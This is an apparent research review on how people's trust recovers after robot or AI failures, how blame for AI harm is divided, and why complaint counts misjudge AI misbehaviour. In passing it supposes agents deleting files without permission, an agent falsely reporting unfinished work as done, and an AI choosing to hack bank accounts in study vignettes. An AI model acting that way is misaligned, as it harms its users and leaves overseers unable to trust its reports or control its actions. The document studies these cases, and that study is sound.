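*I Don’t Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) tested apology and denial face to face. In the study, 82 people played ten rounds of a tablet shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, then used it. It presented this as a competence violation to some players, by exclaiming that it had hit the wrong button, and as an integrity violation to others, by celebrating. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

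When Echo had presented the act as a mistake, players trusted it more after an apology than after a denial (3.54 against 2.73 on a seven-point scale), which matches the results for human applicants. When Echo had celebrated, trust did not differ reliably between the two responses. Denial may have helped less here because the players had just seen Echo celebrate the act it then denied, whereas the students in the hiring experiments had heard only an accusation.

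In the next round, each player received a power-up and could retaliate by freezing Echo. Among those who had seen it celebrate, 60% froze it after a denial and 30% after an apology. The groups had only 20 people each, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yet players who received the apology agreed more strongly that Echo had lied, with an average of 6.50 out of 7 against 5.05 after the denial. The apology seems to have made them surer of the offence but less inclined to punish it, so a count of angry reactions would have made the apologetic robot look less guilty.

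The game also offers evidence on whether people who trust a machine feel more betrayed when it lets them down. Twenty players said they had promised Echo not to freeze it either. They had perhaps the most reason to feel betrayed, but they rated Echo more trustworthy than the other players did. Of these players, 90% never froze Echo, compared with 52% of the others. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they may have been more trusting people.

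Other studies of robots also give evidence against denial, but they don't settle which response is best. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation after both competence and integrity violations. But *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review by Esterwood and Robert that found no consistent pattern in how robots' attempts at repair affect trust. Kox and colleagues also note that some studies favour denials after integrity violations while others find the opposite.

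Some of the inconsistency may arise because an apology can restore one part of trust but not another. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, describes an early experiment in which an apology made an agent likeable again but did little to restore its perceived intelligence. A study that mainly measured liking would therefore find such an apology more successful than one that mainly measured perceived ability.

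### Repair after repeated failures

Most of these experiments involve one failure and one response. Someone who uses an AI system every day will see many failures, and may hear the same apology each time.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust in a robot through its successes and failures. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a storage area. After a success it showed a glad face, and after a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust four times during each task.

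The robot's failures sharply reduced trust. After it apologised, 44% of the lost trust returned in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is sensible, since a sad face is not evidence that the robot can count bricks. But every failure appears to have been followed by the same apology, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one.

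Apologies, explanations and promises seem to work less well as failures accumulate. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should detect and repair their own failures, cites research in which they lost their power to restore perceived ability and integrity. Promises are particularly risky. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes one experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. In another experiment that it cites, trust fell further when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it had not responded to its failure at all.

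The theory of single acts helps explain this. The first failure may look like a lapse of competence. If the robot has promised to do better, a second failure also breaks that promise, which people may take as evidence about its integrity. A promise is therefore useful only if the system actually improves or its users are unlikely to see the next failure.

Many users of AI systems are in the second position. Suppose a million customers each give an agent 100 tasks a year, and it fails seriously once in every 10,000 tasks. Each customer will see a serious failure about once a century on average, but together they will see about 10,000 a year. Each affected customer may be hearing an apology for the first time, so trust could recover after each failure while the fault persists. Repeated apologies can lose their effect only if customers learn about one another's experiences, for example through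 incident reports.

### What an apology reveals about future failures

An apology or a good justification can restore trust without changing how often a system fails. Suppose two companies sell agents that delete files without permission in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. One company apologises frankly and the other says nothing. Customers may trust the first company more, but its agent is no safer. A regulator who compared the companies by surveying customers would be measuring how well they communicate.

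Companies also have a reason to describe a failure in the way that is easiest to forgive. In the hiring experiments, the applicant's incorrect return was the same in every version, but students' reactions depended on whether she was accused of lacking knowledge or of being dishonest. Suppose an agent reports that it has finished work it never did. Its developer could call this a bug even if the agent had learned in training that such reports earn approval. Users would probably find a bug easier to forgive, and most of them could not check whether it was one. Sebo and colleagues warn that robots that misdescribe their failures in this way could mislead people about the robots' abilities and intentions.

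Still, it can be reasonable to respond to an apology. An admission can be evidence of future care, because a company that knows what went wrong is better placed to prevent it from happening again. Harland and colleagues count giving information as one of the main functions of an apology. Explaining what went wrong and why helps the listener judge what to expect next time and how far to trust the speaker.

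Company accounts of bad results provide some evidence for this. The business publication CFO reported a study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens of companies between 1975 and 1995. Companies that attributed poor performance to specific internal causes within their control had better stock performance the following year. Candour may not have caused the better stock performance, since well-run companies may be both more candid and more successful. But if well-run companies are more candid, an outsider can reasonably treat candour as a sign that a company is well run.

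An apology is a sign that a company will fix the cause of a failure only if companies that fix it are more likely to apologise than those that don't. Suppose half of all companies fix the cause, and 80% of them apologise, compared with 40% of the rest. Two-thirds of apologies then come from companies that fix the cause (0.8 divided by 0.8 plus 0.4), so a customer who hears one should raise her estimate that the company will do so from 50% to 67%. If every company apologises, her estimate should stay at 50%.

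Apologies by AI systems may often be uninformative in this way. A developer can easily make a chatbot apologise after every error, and a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations cannot act on its own promise to do better. People learn more from an apology that a careless company would lose by copying, such as one that makes a specific admission usable in court or commits the company to a change that others can check. Harland and colleagues count keeping such commitments as part of an apology. If the company behind the accountant's agent promised to block deletions without her approval, she could test the promise with a folder of dummy files.

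## Who gets blamed when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, people can blame the system itself, its user, its deployer or its developer. Their choice affects who hears about the failure. Suppose an AI agent deletes an accountant's invoices. If she blames the agent's developer, she may write to the developer. If she blames the firm that sold her the subscription, she may write to that firm, which might never pass her message on. If she blames the way she worded her instructions, she has little reason to write to anybody.

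People mostly blame the machine in some experiments and the human working with it in others. Much of this difference comes from what participants knew about who chose the harmful act, and from how the researchers measured blame.

### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked 50 people to judge a story in which a user, Henry Brown, tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45.

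In two further experiments, with about 160 people each, Carro and Lagnado varied who set the goal, who chose to hack and whether a human or the AI did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings.

| Story | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
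| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose to hack than when it hacked on Brown's order. When the AI chose to hack, also giving it a goal of its own made no measurable difference to how much they blamed it.

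Participants also judged a human more harshly than an AI in the same role. A human who chose to hack scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI. Even for the harmless request for money, a human scored 50 and an AI 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse an order or to act on their own initiative. They cite a similar result from *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), in which participants read about a farm manager using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Those participants blamed a robot manager less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

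Averaged over the three stories in which the AI did the hacking, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the human (73 against 60) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). Within each story, blame differed widely between the two, but the differences went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out in the average. The differences in causality did not cancel out because Brown's order to hack had a larger effect on blame. When he gave that order, he scored 39 points more than the AI for blame but only 20 points more as a cause. An investigator who asks witnesses what caused an incident may therefore hear more about the AI than one who asks who was at fault.

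Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system even though tests showed that it could suggest attacks on banks. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78, below Brown's (88) but far above the AI's (49). These participants readily blamed humans, although some philosophers worry that autonomous systems create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can properly answer for what a machine does.

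In another version, Brown made only the harmless request, and the developer had not tested the system properly. People gave Brown an average blame rating of 36, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, which did not mention the developer. His rating fell even though the new story added a reason to blame him, that he had left the AI unsupervised and gone shopping. The AI's rating changed little. Brown's rating was lower still, at 28, in an experiment that left out the developer but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The blame a user receives therefore seems to depend partly on how many others people know they could blame.

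### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Carro and Lagnado's stories state exactly who decided what, but users and managers often have less information. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, which covers four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team that processed loans at a bank and consisted of either two humans or a human and an AI system. An audit found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100.

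Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of blame for working with an AI than for working with another human, even when they imagined being that human. In one experiment, they assigned themselves an average of 59 points when working with an AI and 48 when working with a colleague. This is surprising because people usually try to avoid blame, and the story gave them no evidence against themselves. It made no reliable difference whether the team had falsified clients' financial information or merely put the wrong file numbers on applications.

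Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume the human had the real discretion. In the experiment that tested this, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point shift in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. Two other explanations, that the AI threatened people's sense of their own worth and that it seemed to have less of a mind, did not account for the shift.

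### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet the control room gave the operators misleading information about the water, and managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters where the accident began.

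Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them. Elish criticises the rules for certifying autopilots, which treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules.

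People can blame an AI system's human operator before investigators establish the facts. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber had disabled automatic braking. They also noted that the driver had not braked in time.

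Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way to see the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over just after a highly publicised accident.

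She chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 had made real mistakes, and she objects to how much of the blame they received.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in two of the experiments but less than 3 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

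Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to a fall in blame for the machine. In one experiment, the machine's blame score was 68 when it filled both roles and 57 when it was the main driver and a human was meant to intervene. This supports Elish's idea that a human's presence protects the technology, but it is weaker evidence that the blame shifts to the human.

People do not always place less blame on machines than on humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently, and participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. Perhaps people blame a machine less only when it shares a task with a human, as in the study by Awad and colleagues, where a human and a machine shared control of a car.

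### Does blaming the machine excuse the people behind it?

People who see an AI system as having a mind might blame it more and its makers less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 101 people, who read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Others read about an unnamed algorithm. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the team that managed it, the programmer, the company and the government.

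The humanlike AI, Tony, received 10% of the responsibility, and the unnamed algorithm received 6%. The company received 23% when the AI was Tony and 29% when it was the unnamed algorithm. Both differences only just passed a one-tailed significance test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test, so the evidence that a humanlike AI reduces the company's share of responsibility is weak.

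In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate seven-point scale. They again blamed the AI more when it was described as humanlike (3.0 against 2.4), but they did not blame the company less. They liked and trusted both versions of the AI about equally, which is further evidence that blame and trust can change separately.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) also used separate scales for humans and machines, and found that people still blamed the humans. In one experiment, 145 people read about accidents such as a factory worker's injury on a production line. They blamed the equipment slightly more when the story called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine", by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but they blamed the manager responsible for safety just as much either way. In another experiment, 282 people read about a military robot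 involved in the death of a girl. They blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one (3.5 against 3.0), but the robot's sophistication had no reliable effect on blame for the commanding officer or the robot's operator. In both experiments, participants blamed the humans much more than the robot.

An experiment with real money suggests that delegating a task to a machine can still help a person avoid punishment. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people in a German laboratory solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and an algorithm that performed equally well for others. The affected participants could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

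In the group with the algorithm, decision-makers who relied on their own work and failed received an average of 8.5 units. Those who delegated to the algorithm received 13.0 when it failed, so delegating spared them about 44 cents of punishment. Delegating to a person who failed made no significant difference (8.3 units against 7.3). Feier and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the algorithm helped more than the human delegate did, and a significant difference in one group but not the other is not enough to show that it did.

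Participants did not appear to exploit this advantage. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were more likely to delegate when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict partly because only one made it clear who was at fault. In the delegation experiment, the algorithm did the whole task and failed alone, so people had a reason to go easier on the person who had delegated it. In the lending team, the mistake could have been the human's, and participants tended to assume it was. Real incidents often begin like the lending case, because a bad result may appear long before anyone has examined the logs. This may also be why operators get so much blame just after an accident.

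The way researchers measure blame can also make it look as if blame has shifted. Suppose a person rates blame on separate scales and gives a company 80 points and an AI system 20. After reading that the AI has intentions, she raises its rating to 40 and leaves the company's at 80. If she had to divide 100% between them instead, the company's share would fall from 80% to 67% (80 divided by 120), even though she blames it as much as before. This could explain why Joo found a lower share for the company only when responsibility had to add up to 100%.

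It could also affect the results for lending teams, where participants divided responsibility between two members. If a participant would give herself and a human colleague 60 points of blame each, her share is 50%. If she would give an AI partner only 40, her share rises to 60%, although she feels no guiltier. This 10-point shift is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues observed. Their sliders therefore cannot show whether people who work with AI blame themselves more or just blame their partner less. Separate ratings of each member would answer this question.

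Even when people rate each party on a separate scale, their judgment of one may still affect their judgment of another. When Carro and Lagnado introduced the developer, participants blamed Brown less, although they could have blamed everyone as much as they liked. Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more reduced the blame people gave the other.

### What happens to the complaint

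A user who blames herself for an agent's failure may leave no record of it. The accountant, whose agent ignored a clear instruction to "ask before deleting", might decide that she should have written "never delete", change her instructions and tell nobody. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Nyilasy and colleagues did not measure whether people report errors, so it is unclear how many complaints self-blame prevents. Some people may report the failure anyway, to warn others.

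Blaming an employee can also keep people outside the company from learning about a fault in an AI system. A bank that thinks its loan officer approved the wrong applications may retrain her and record the case as human error. If the AI model was at fault, its developer never hears about it, and other banks that use the model may go on making the same mistake.

People who blame the AI itself still need a person or company to complain to. Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that they will often blame a responsible human too, so blaming the machine need not prevent a complaint. However, they may complain to the deployer because that is the company they know.

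People harmed by an AI system may not think of its developer. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer heavily, but only after reading that it had skipped tests or ignored the results. An accountant who uses an AI agent, for example, has no access to the agent's test records. The developer may therefore escape early complaints because the evidence against it is in its own files.

If the leniency in the delegation experiment carries over to workplaces, a manager who delegates a decision to an AI system may also face fewer complaints when the decision goes wrong. The people affected could lose just as much but be less likely to take action against the manager.

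A reported failure may be put in the wrong category. If a user orders an AI system to hack a bank, most people will blame the user. But a system that carries out the order has misbehaved too, because it has broken the law. A regulator that classifies reports by who deserves the most blame would record the case as misuse by the user and leave it out of its count of AI misbehaviour.

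## What has to happen before misbehaviour becomes a complaint?

Before an AI system's misbehaviour becomes a complaint, someone has to notice it, blame the system or the company behind it, and decide to report it. The accountant noticed her missing invoices and blamed the agent, but she told only a colleague. If the agent had deleted only duplicates, she might never have noticed that it had ignored her instruction to ask first.

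The expected number of reports is therefore a product of five numbers:

*reports = uses × misbehaviour rate × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the AI system or its maker × chance of reporting*

Uses can be tasks, conversations or any other measure of exposure. Each chance applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. For example, the chance of reporting is the share of people who report a problem among those who noticed it and blamed the system or its maker.

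The formula covers only reports of real misbehaviour. People also complain about products that have done nothing wrong, and an analyst has to account for those complaints separately.

### An invented example

Suppose that people trust system A and distrust system B. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | System A (trusted) | System B (distrusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
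| Cases of misbehaviour | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Cases that users notice | 4,000 (20%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Cases they blame on the system or its maker | 2,000 (50%) | 4,800 (80%) |
| Cases they report | 20 (1%) | 96 (2%) |

System B misbehaves half as often as system A but draws nearly five times as many complaints. A regulator with time to investigate only one of them would pick the wrong one if it chose by number of complaints.

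The three chances affect the ranking differently. If B's users differed from A's only in how much they noticed, B would draw 30 complaints to A's 20. If they differed only in how often they reported, both systems would draw 20. If they differed only in whom they blamed, B would draw 16 and the ranking would be correct.

Trust can also increase complaints. Perhaps A's users trust the company to fix what they report, so 10% rather than 1% of those who blame the system report it. System A then draws 200 complaints, about twice as many as B. Or perhaps B's users expect nothing from the company and cancel their subscriptions without complaining. If only 0.25% of those who blame B report it, it draws 12 complaints and looks safer than A. In both cases the ranking is now correct, but only by luck.

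People may also use a system more because they trust it. If A had two million uses, it would draw 40 complaints without behaving any worse. Dividing complaints by uses corrects for this, but not for differences in noticing, blaming or reporting.

### Trust and noticing

People who trust a system seem likely to check it less and so miss more of its misbehaviour, and some evidence supports this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which trust predicted reliance on AI, including reliance on wrong answers. In one study it cites, people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, even though doing so left them and others worse off. Some people also trust a system after little experience of it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature that required them to stop and check its work at set points. Even so, 22 of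 them reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking.

But *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no detectable link between trust and checking among 153 frequent chatbot users. They rated how far they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked its information before acting on it. The correlation was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, in the expected direction but not statistically significant. A strong link is therefore unlikely among people like these, who were mostly young students in technical fields, but a weak one is possible.

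Pyae's participants described their own habits, and people may overstate how often they check answers. They may also check an answer and miss the error.

Most other studies can't fill this gap. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, and few measured whether they doubted it. A participant who acts on a false answer may have seen nothing wrong, or may have had doubts and gone ahead because checking was too much work. Only in the second case has she noticed something she could complain about.

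A product's design also affects what users notice. People rely on an AI system more when its output is hard to check, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Blanchard and colleagues report that links to sources, which make checking easier, tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. A company that adds links to sources might therefore receive more complaints than a competitor whose chatbot gives persuasive explanations, even if both chatbots make the same errors.

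Users also check some kinds of output more than others. In Pyae's survey, 68% of respondents said they always verify facts, but only 37% said they always verify creative ideas, so complaints will probably overrepresent factual errors.

On balance, trust probably makes people somewhat less likely to notice misbehaviour. But the gap between 20% and 60% in the invented example is much larger than these studies justify. People will notice some misbehaviour however much they trust the system. The accountant would have noticed at the end of the month that her invoices were missing, even if she had never checked the agent's work.

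### Trust and blaming

The evidence on blame is mixed too. Prior trust hardly predicted blame in the driving experiments, but people who liked AI blamed the medical adviser less. When the cause of a failure is unclear, a trusting user may blame her own instructions instead of the system.

Marketing researchers have found a related pattern. In *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher (2006) tested two ideas about customers who have a strong relationship with a firm. The first, "love is blind", is that these customers want revenge less than others do when they think the firm could not have controlled the failure. The second is that their "love becomes hate" when they think it could have. The results supported the first idea.

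A loyal user of an AI agent might therefore forgive a data centre outage more readily than a new user would. It is less certain whether she would also be angrier about a feature the company released without testing.

### Leaving, complaining and loyalty

Very few failures are reported. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use*, a study of US drug-safety reports, cites an estimate that voluntary reporting systems capture only about 6% of the harmful events that follow the use of medicines. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers found 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff reported.

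Both figures compare the number of reports with the total number of incidents, so they combine failures to notice, blame and report. System A in the invented example also produces one report for every 1,000 cases of misbehaviour.

People who blame a company can also stop using its product. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He later explained that he had assumed exit generally required no sacrifice from customers unless they were loyal, whereas voice usually took time, effort and perhaps money. In his theory, loyal customers are slower to leave and more likely to complain, because they would rather see a product improve than abandon it.

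If AI users who distrust a product tend to leave instead of complaining, trust could increase complaints. A user who distrusts a chatbot can switch to a competitor's within a minute, and the company may never learn why she left. An employee whose firm chose the software can't leave so easily, so she has more reason to complain. Complaints per use might therefore differ between a consumer product and a workplace product even if both ran on the same model.

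Pyae's survey weakly supports the link between trust and voice. People who trusted the chatbot more were slightly more comfortable telling it that it was wrong (a correlation of 0.22, though calculating it another way gave a non-significant 0.12). However, correcting a chatbot is different from complaining to its maker, and a user who gets the right answer after correcting it may see no need to complain.

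Loyal customers can also retaliate against a company. Grégoire and Fisher (2007), in *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, surveyed 226 airline passengers who had complained to the Canadian Transportation Agency after their airline failed to resolve a problem. Passengers recalled how strong their relationship with the airline had been, how fairly it had treated them and whether they felt betrayed. Those who felt more betrayed pressed harder for compensation or other redress and were more likely to retaliate, for example by criticising the airline to friends or complaining to get publicity.

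A strong relationship with the airline deepened passengers' sense of betrayal only when they thought that both the outcome and the airline's handling of their case were unfair. These passengers felt the most betrayed. Passengers with strong relationships who thought either was fair felt relatively little betrayal. In the accountant's case, a refund or a helpful reply might be enough to prevent a sense of betrayal, while a refusal in a scripted email might provoke it.

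This is more direct evidence than the experiments on betrayal aversion. But every passenger in the survey had already complained, so the results cannot show whether loyal customers are more likely to complain. Grégoire and Fisher note that most earlier research found that strong relationships protect firms after a failure. Even in their sample, passengers who had trusted the airline more were slightly less likely to spread criticism of it (a correlation of −0.16).

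The agency gave an airline 60 days to settle the matter before stepping in. Its complaint count therefore depended both on how often airlines lost bags or cancelled flights and on how well they treated unhappy customers. A regulator that hears about AI systems mainly from people a company has already turned away would face the same problem.

Anger also fades. *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) found that people who had complained online about a company wanted revenge less as time passed but wanted to avoid the company more. In Hirschman's terms, they moved from voice towards exit. A customer who does not complain soon after a failure may never complain unless something reminds her of it.

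### Reports from inside a workplace

Many people who use AI at work would report a failure to a manager rather than to the AI company. Whether they do may depend on how much they trust the manager. Amy Edmondson found evidence of this in hospitals, according to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*.

Edmondson found that hospital units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Trained investigators recorded errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months, using patients' charts, visits to the units and confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately asked staff about their managers and teams.

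Staff in the well-led units were probably more willing to report errors, though they may instead have made more of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that they also found in patients' charts. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

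With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be partly chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that were detected. Still, detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and anyone who treated these as the true rates might have punished the best-run units.

A bank that uses AI to process loans could make the same mistake. If one branch reports thirty errors by the system and another reports three, the second branch may have a manager who blames the loan officer whenever the AI gets something wrong. Its staff might distrust the AI just as much as their colleagues do but report fewer of its errors.

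### Toyota and the effect of publicity

Publicity can change the number of complaints faster than any change in the product can. In August 2009, a Toyota-made Lexus crashed near San Diego after an unsecured floor mat trapped its accelerator pedal, and four people died. Toyota announced a recall over trapped pedals that October, and another in January 2010 over pedals that could stick. Congress held seven hearings in the next four months. Some witnesses suspected the electronic throttle, which controls the engine using signals from the accelerator pedal.

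Complaints to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about vehicles of all makes rose from more than 38,000 in 2009 to more than 65,000 in 2010. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) attributes the rise mainly to publicity. NHTSA searched its records from January 2000 to early March 2010 and found about 3,000 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, 71% of them received after the October 2009 recall.

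Many of the new complaints were about old incidents. Over the previous decade, owners had sent 64% of complaints of all kinds within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration came that soon, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old. Complaints that alleged deaths rose even more sharply, from 11 in almost ten years to 39 in the five months after the recall. Half of those newly reported incidents were more than two years old. Complaints about other manufacturers' vehicles increased too.

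NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle, and NASA found no electronic cause of the powerful acceleration that drivers described. NHTSA identified two mechanical defects, the trapped pedals and the sticking pedals, for which Toyota had already recalled vehicles. But most complaints concerned cars that had been stationary or moving very slowly, and drivers often reported that the brakes had failed. NHTSA concluded that in such cases the driver had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. Data recorders in the crashed cars it inspected supported this, except in one car, where something had trapped the pedal.

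Publicity probably made owners more likely to complain to NHTSA by making them aware that they could. It may also have led drivers to blame Toyota for incidents that had puzzled them or that they had put down to their own error. Some of the drivers who had blamed themselves were probably right, so the count also included complaints about cars that had no defect.

The argument continued after these findings. Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy, objected that NASA had found electronic failures that could cause unwanted acceleration and that Toyota had heavily influenced the work. NASA had confirmed that two faults could in theory combine to cause it, but found no evidence that this had happened on the road. In October 2013, a jury found against Toyota in a case about the electronic throttle, according to doc.surf's *2009–2011 Toyota vehicle recalls*. The dispute is about what caused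 the acceleration. Whatever the cause, new failures cannot explain a sudden rise in reports of incidents from years earlier.

### Stimulated reporting in drug safety

Drug-safety specialists call this effect stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. A well-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,422 reports to the World Health Organization of heart attacks in people taking the drug. In 93% of them, the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but the report arrived afterwards.

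Unlike Toyota's electronics, rofecoxib turned out to be dangerous in the way people suspected. Reports can surge after publicity whether the suspicion is right or wrong, so a regulator cannot tell from the surge alone whether the danger is real.

The more serious failure came before the publicity. The World Health Organization's database had no report linking the drug to a heart attack until late 2003, but Patadia and colleagues looked back through European health records and found a strong association from the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not depend on anyone suspecting the drug, though it may have overstated the risk because it did not correct for other differences between patients.

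Doctors had noticed the heart attacks. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors failed to connect them with rofecoxib because many patients taking it already had illnesses that raise the risk of heart attack. In the formula, the chance of noticing was high but the chance of blaming the drug was close to zero.

### Detecting a problem and estimating its rate

Biased complaints can still be useful, because a regulator needs much less information to detect a new problem than to estimate how common it is. NHTSA calls complaints a "valuable defect screening tool" despite what happened with Toyota. Its staff read every complaint and interview owners or inspect vehicles when one suggests a defect. Drug regulators use reports in a similar way. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* describes voluntary reports as useful for finding uncommon or unexpected reactions but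 of limited use for estimating how often they occur.

Distinctive failures are the easiest to detect. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, a search of US drug reports, discusses a rule that treats three reports as a possible signal. The rule was designed for conditions such as a severe skin reaction that affects about one person in a million, where three cases among users of one drug are unlikely to be a coincidence. About 1% of people have a gambling disorder, so three reports of gambling by people on the same drug are much weaker evidence.

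An AI agent that emails one client's tax return to another has made a distinctive mistake, and a single report with a copy of the email could justify an investigation. If an agent chose slightly worse investments for its users than it should, the harm would be harder to notice, as it was with rofecoxib, because people often lose money on investments and few would suspect the agent.

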